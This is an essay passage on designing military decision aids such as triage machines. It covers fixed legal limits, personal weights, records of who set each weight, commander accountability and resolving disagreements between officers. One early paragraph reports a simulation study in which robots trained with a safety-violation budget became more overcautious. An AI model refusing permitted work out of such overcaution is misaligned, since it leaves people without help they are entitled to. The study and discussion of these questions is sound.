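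A machine should respond differently to orders that cross a legal limit. If a medic tells it to rank casualties by unit, it should refuse, explain why, and offer a ranking by urgency. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) gave people short written scenarios, such as a supervisor telling a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. People rated refusals that offered a safe alternative, such as fetching a trolley, as the most trustworthy. These were ratings of imagined robots, so they are only weak evidence about medics under pressure.

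### Limits first, then personal weights

Kuzmenko and Shvai also simulated robots trained in different ways. Removing forbidden actions from the robots' options eliminated unsafe obedience. Training robots with a budget for safety violations also made them safer, but more likely to be overcautious. These results support the Government Analysis Function's advice to set absolute limits before applying weights.

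*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws a useful distinction for thinking about such limits, between a first-order decision, such as which path to take, and a second-order decision about how to choose, for instance by following a rule or delegating. An army can make the second-order decision in advance, with lawyers and doctors present, so that medics don't have to debate the Geneva Convention while two patients are bleeding.

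A triage machine built this way would rank casualties by medical urgency, giving no weight to unit, nationality or blame. The medic's own profile would apply only to choices that the law and the army leave open, such as when to search for more casualties.

Designers would still have to check for indirect bias. A machine that gives weight to how soon a patient could return to duty will favour its own side's soldiers, since a captured enemy will not return to duty. Changing only the casualty's unit, as in the test of written explanations, might not reveal this bias. The designer would have to keep the injuries the same and change everything that goes with being an enemy, including the prospect of returning to duty.

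The medic must also be able to correct the machine's facts. Suppose the machine ranks an enemy's wound as more urgent than a comrade's, but the medic has just found that the comrade has stopped breathing. If the medic couldn't change the order, the machine would be applying the law to the wrong facts. The medic should be able to change the urgency score, but not the rule that urgency determines the order of treatment. Some medics might exaggerate their comrades' injuries, so the machine should log each correction for later review.

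An organisation can set a range for priorities that the law leaves open. Headquarters might let officers choose any weight on time between 40 and 70 per cent, with the rest shared equally between discoverability and fuel. Vehicles A and B tie at 50 per cent, so the officer's choice can still decide which one goes. If headquarters narrowed the range to between 60 and 70 per cent, A would win at every permitted weight, so the officer could not change the advice by moving the slider.

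### Recording who set each weight

A display that shows the source of each weight can also show who is allowed to change that weight. The table gives an example with invented settings for a triage machine.

| Setting | Value | Set by | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of treatment | Medical urgency only | The army's lawyers, under Article 12 | Nobody during a mission |
| Danger the medic may accept | Moderate | Brigade commander, this morning | Brigade commander |
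| Search or stay | Leans towards searching | The medic, last month | The medic, at any time |
| Urgency of casualty 4 | High | The machine's estimate | The medic, with a reason |

A record like this helps divide responsibility. The commander is responsible for the limit on danger, the medic for the preference for searching and the decision to use the machine in this case, and the designer for whether the machine follows its settings.

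Hepworth and colleagues argue that commanders can direct machines with more autonomy much as they direct people, by setting intent and constraints and then monitoring progress. They prefer the term "meaningful human command" to "meaningful human control", which they think implies constant supervision. In the Australian doctrine they cite, responsibility, authority and accountability belong to the commander. They concede that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

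Formal authority is not enough if a commander has no time to use it. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes an officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI system has recommended. The officer has to ask a legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article argues that, in practice, Australian commanders in this position follow whichever standard the ally built into the tool. A medic who borrowed an ally's triage machine could have the same problem.

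The article proposes that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike. It also proposes a written record for later review. A designer could add the weights, and who set them, to both the readout and the record. The article also suggests a new legal review whenever a supplier updates or replaces the model, which would make sense for triage too. Yamin and colleagues found that models given no instructions differ in their priorities, so an update could change a machine's priorities without anyone deciding to.

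Even a well-chosen setting will become outdated. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as a process that continues after delivery and includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Personal weights could expire after a few months unless the operator confirms them, and the organisation could review its limits after each operation. Operators should not be able to relax those limits during an operation, when the pressure to do so is strongest.

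### When members of a team disagree

Two officers who share a machine may both have weights within the permitted range and still want different vehicles. Averaging their weights can select a vehicle that neither of them would choose, even though the method looks fair. Suppose a third vehicle, C, scores 30 for time, 35 for discoverability and 40 for fuel. One officer weights these 80/10/10, and the other weights them 10/80/10. As before, the lowest total wins.

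| | First officer (80/10/10) | Second officer (10/80/10) | Average (45/45/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | **28** | 63 | 45.5 |
| Vehicle B | 46 | **25** | 35.5 |
| Vehicle C | 31.5 | 35 | **33.25** |

C may be a reasonable compromise, since it is both officers' second choice. Averaging the officers' weights can never select a vehicle that both rank below the same alternative, because each vehicle's total under the averaged weights is the mean of the two officers' totals. But a compromise is useless when partly meeting each officer's needs is not enough. If the first officer needs a time score below 25 and the second needs a discoverability score below 30, C meets neither requirement.

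Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the second officer overstates how much concealment matters and claims weights of 0/100/0, the average becomes 40/55/5. B's total is then 33 and C's is 33.25, so the second officer gets B.

A better rule is to apply the shared limits first and then calculate the best option separately under each person's weights. If the results agree, the machine can recommend that option. If they don't, it should show each person's first choice and any compromise, and the person in charge of the mission should decide. When there is no time for that, the machine should use the weights of a lead whom the team named beforehand. This is less democratic than using the 45/45/10 average, which nobody chose, but everyone can predict what the machine will do, and somebody has agreed to take responsibility for the weights.
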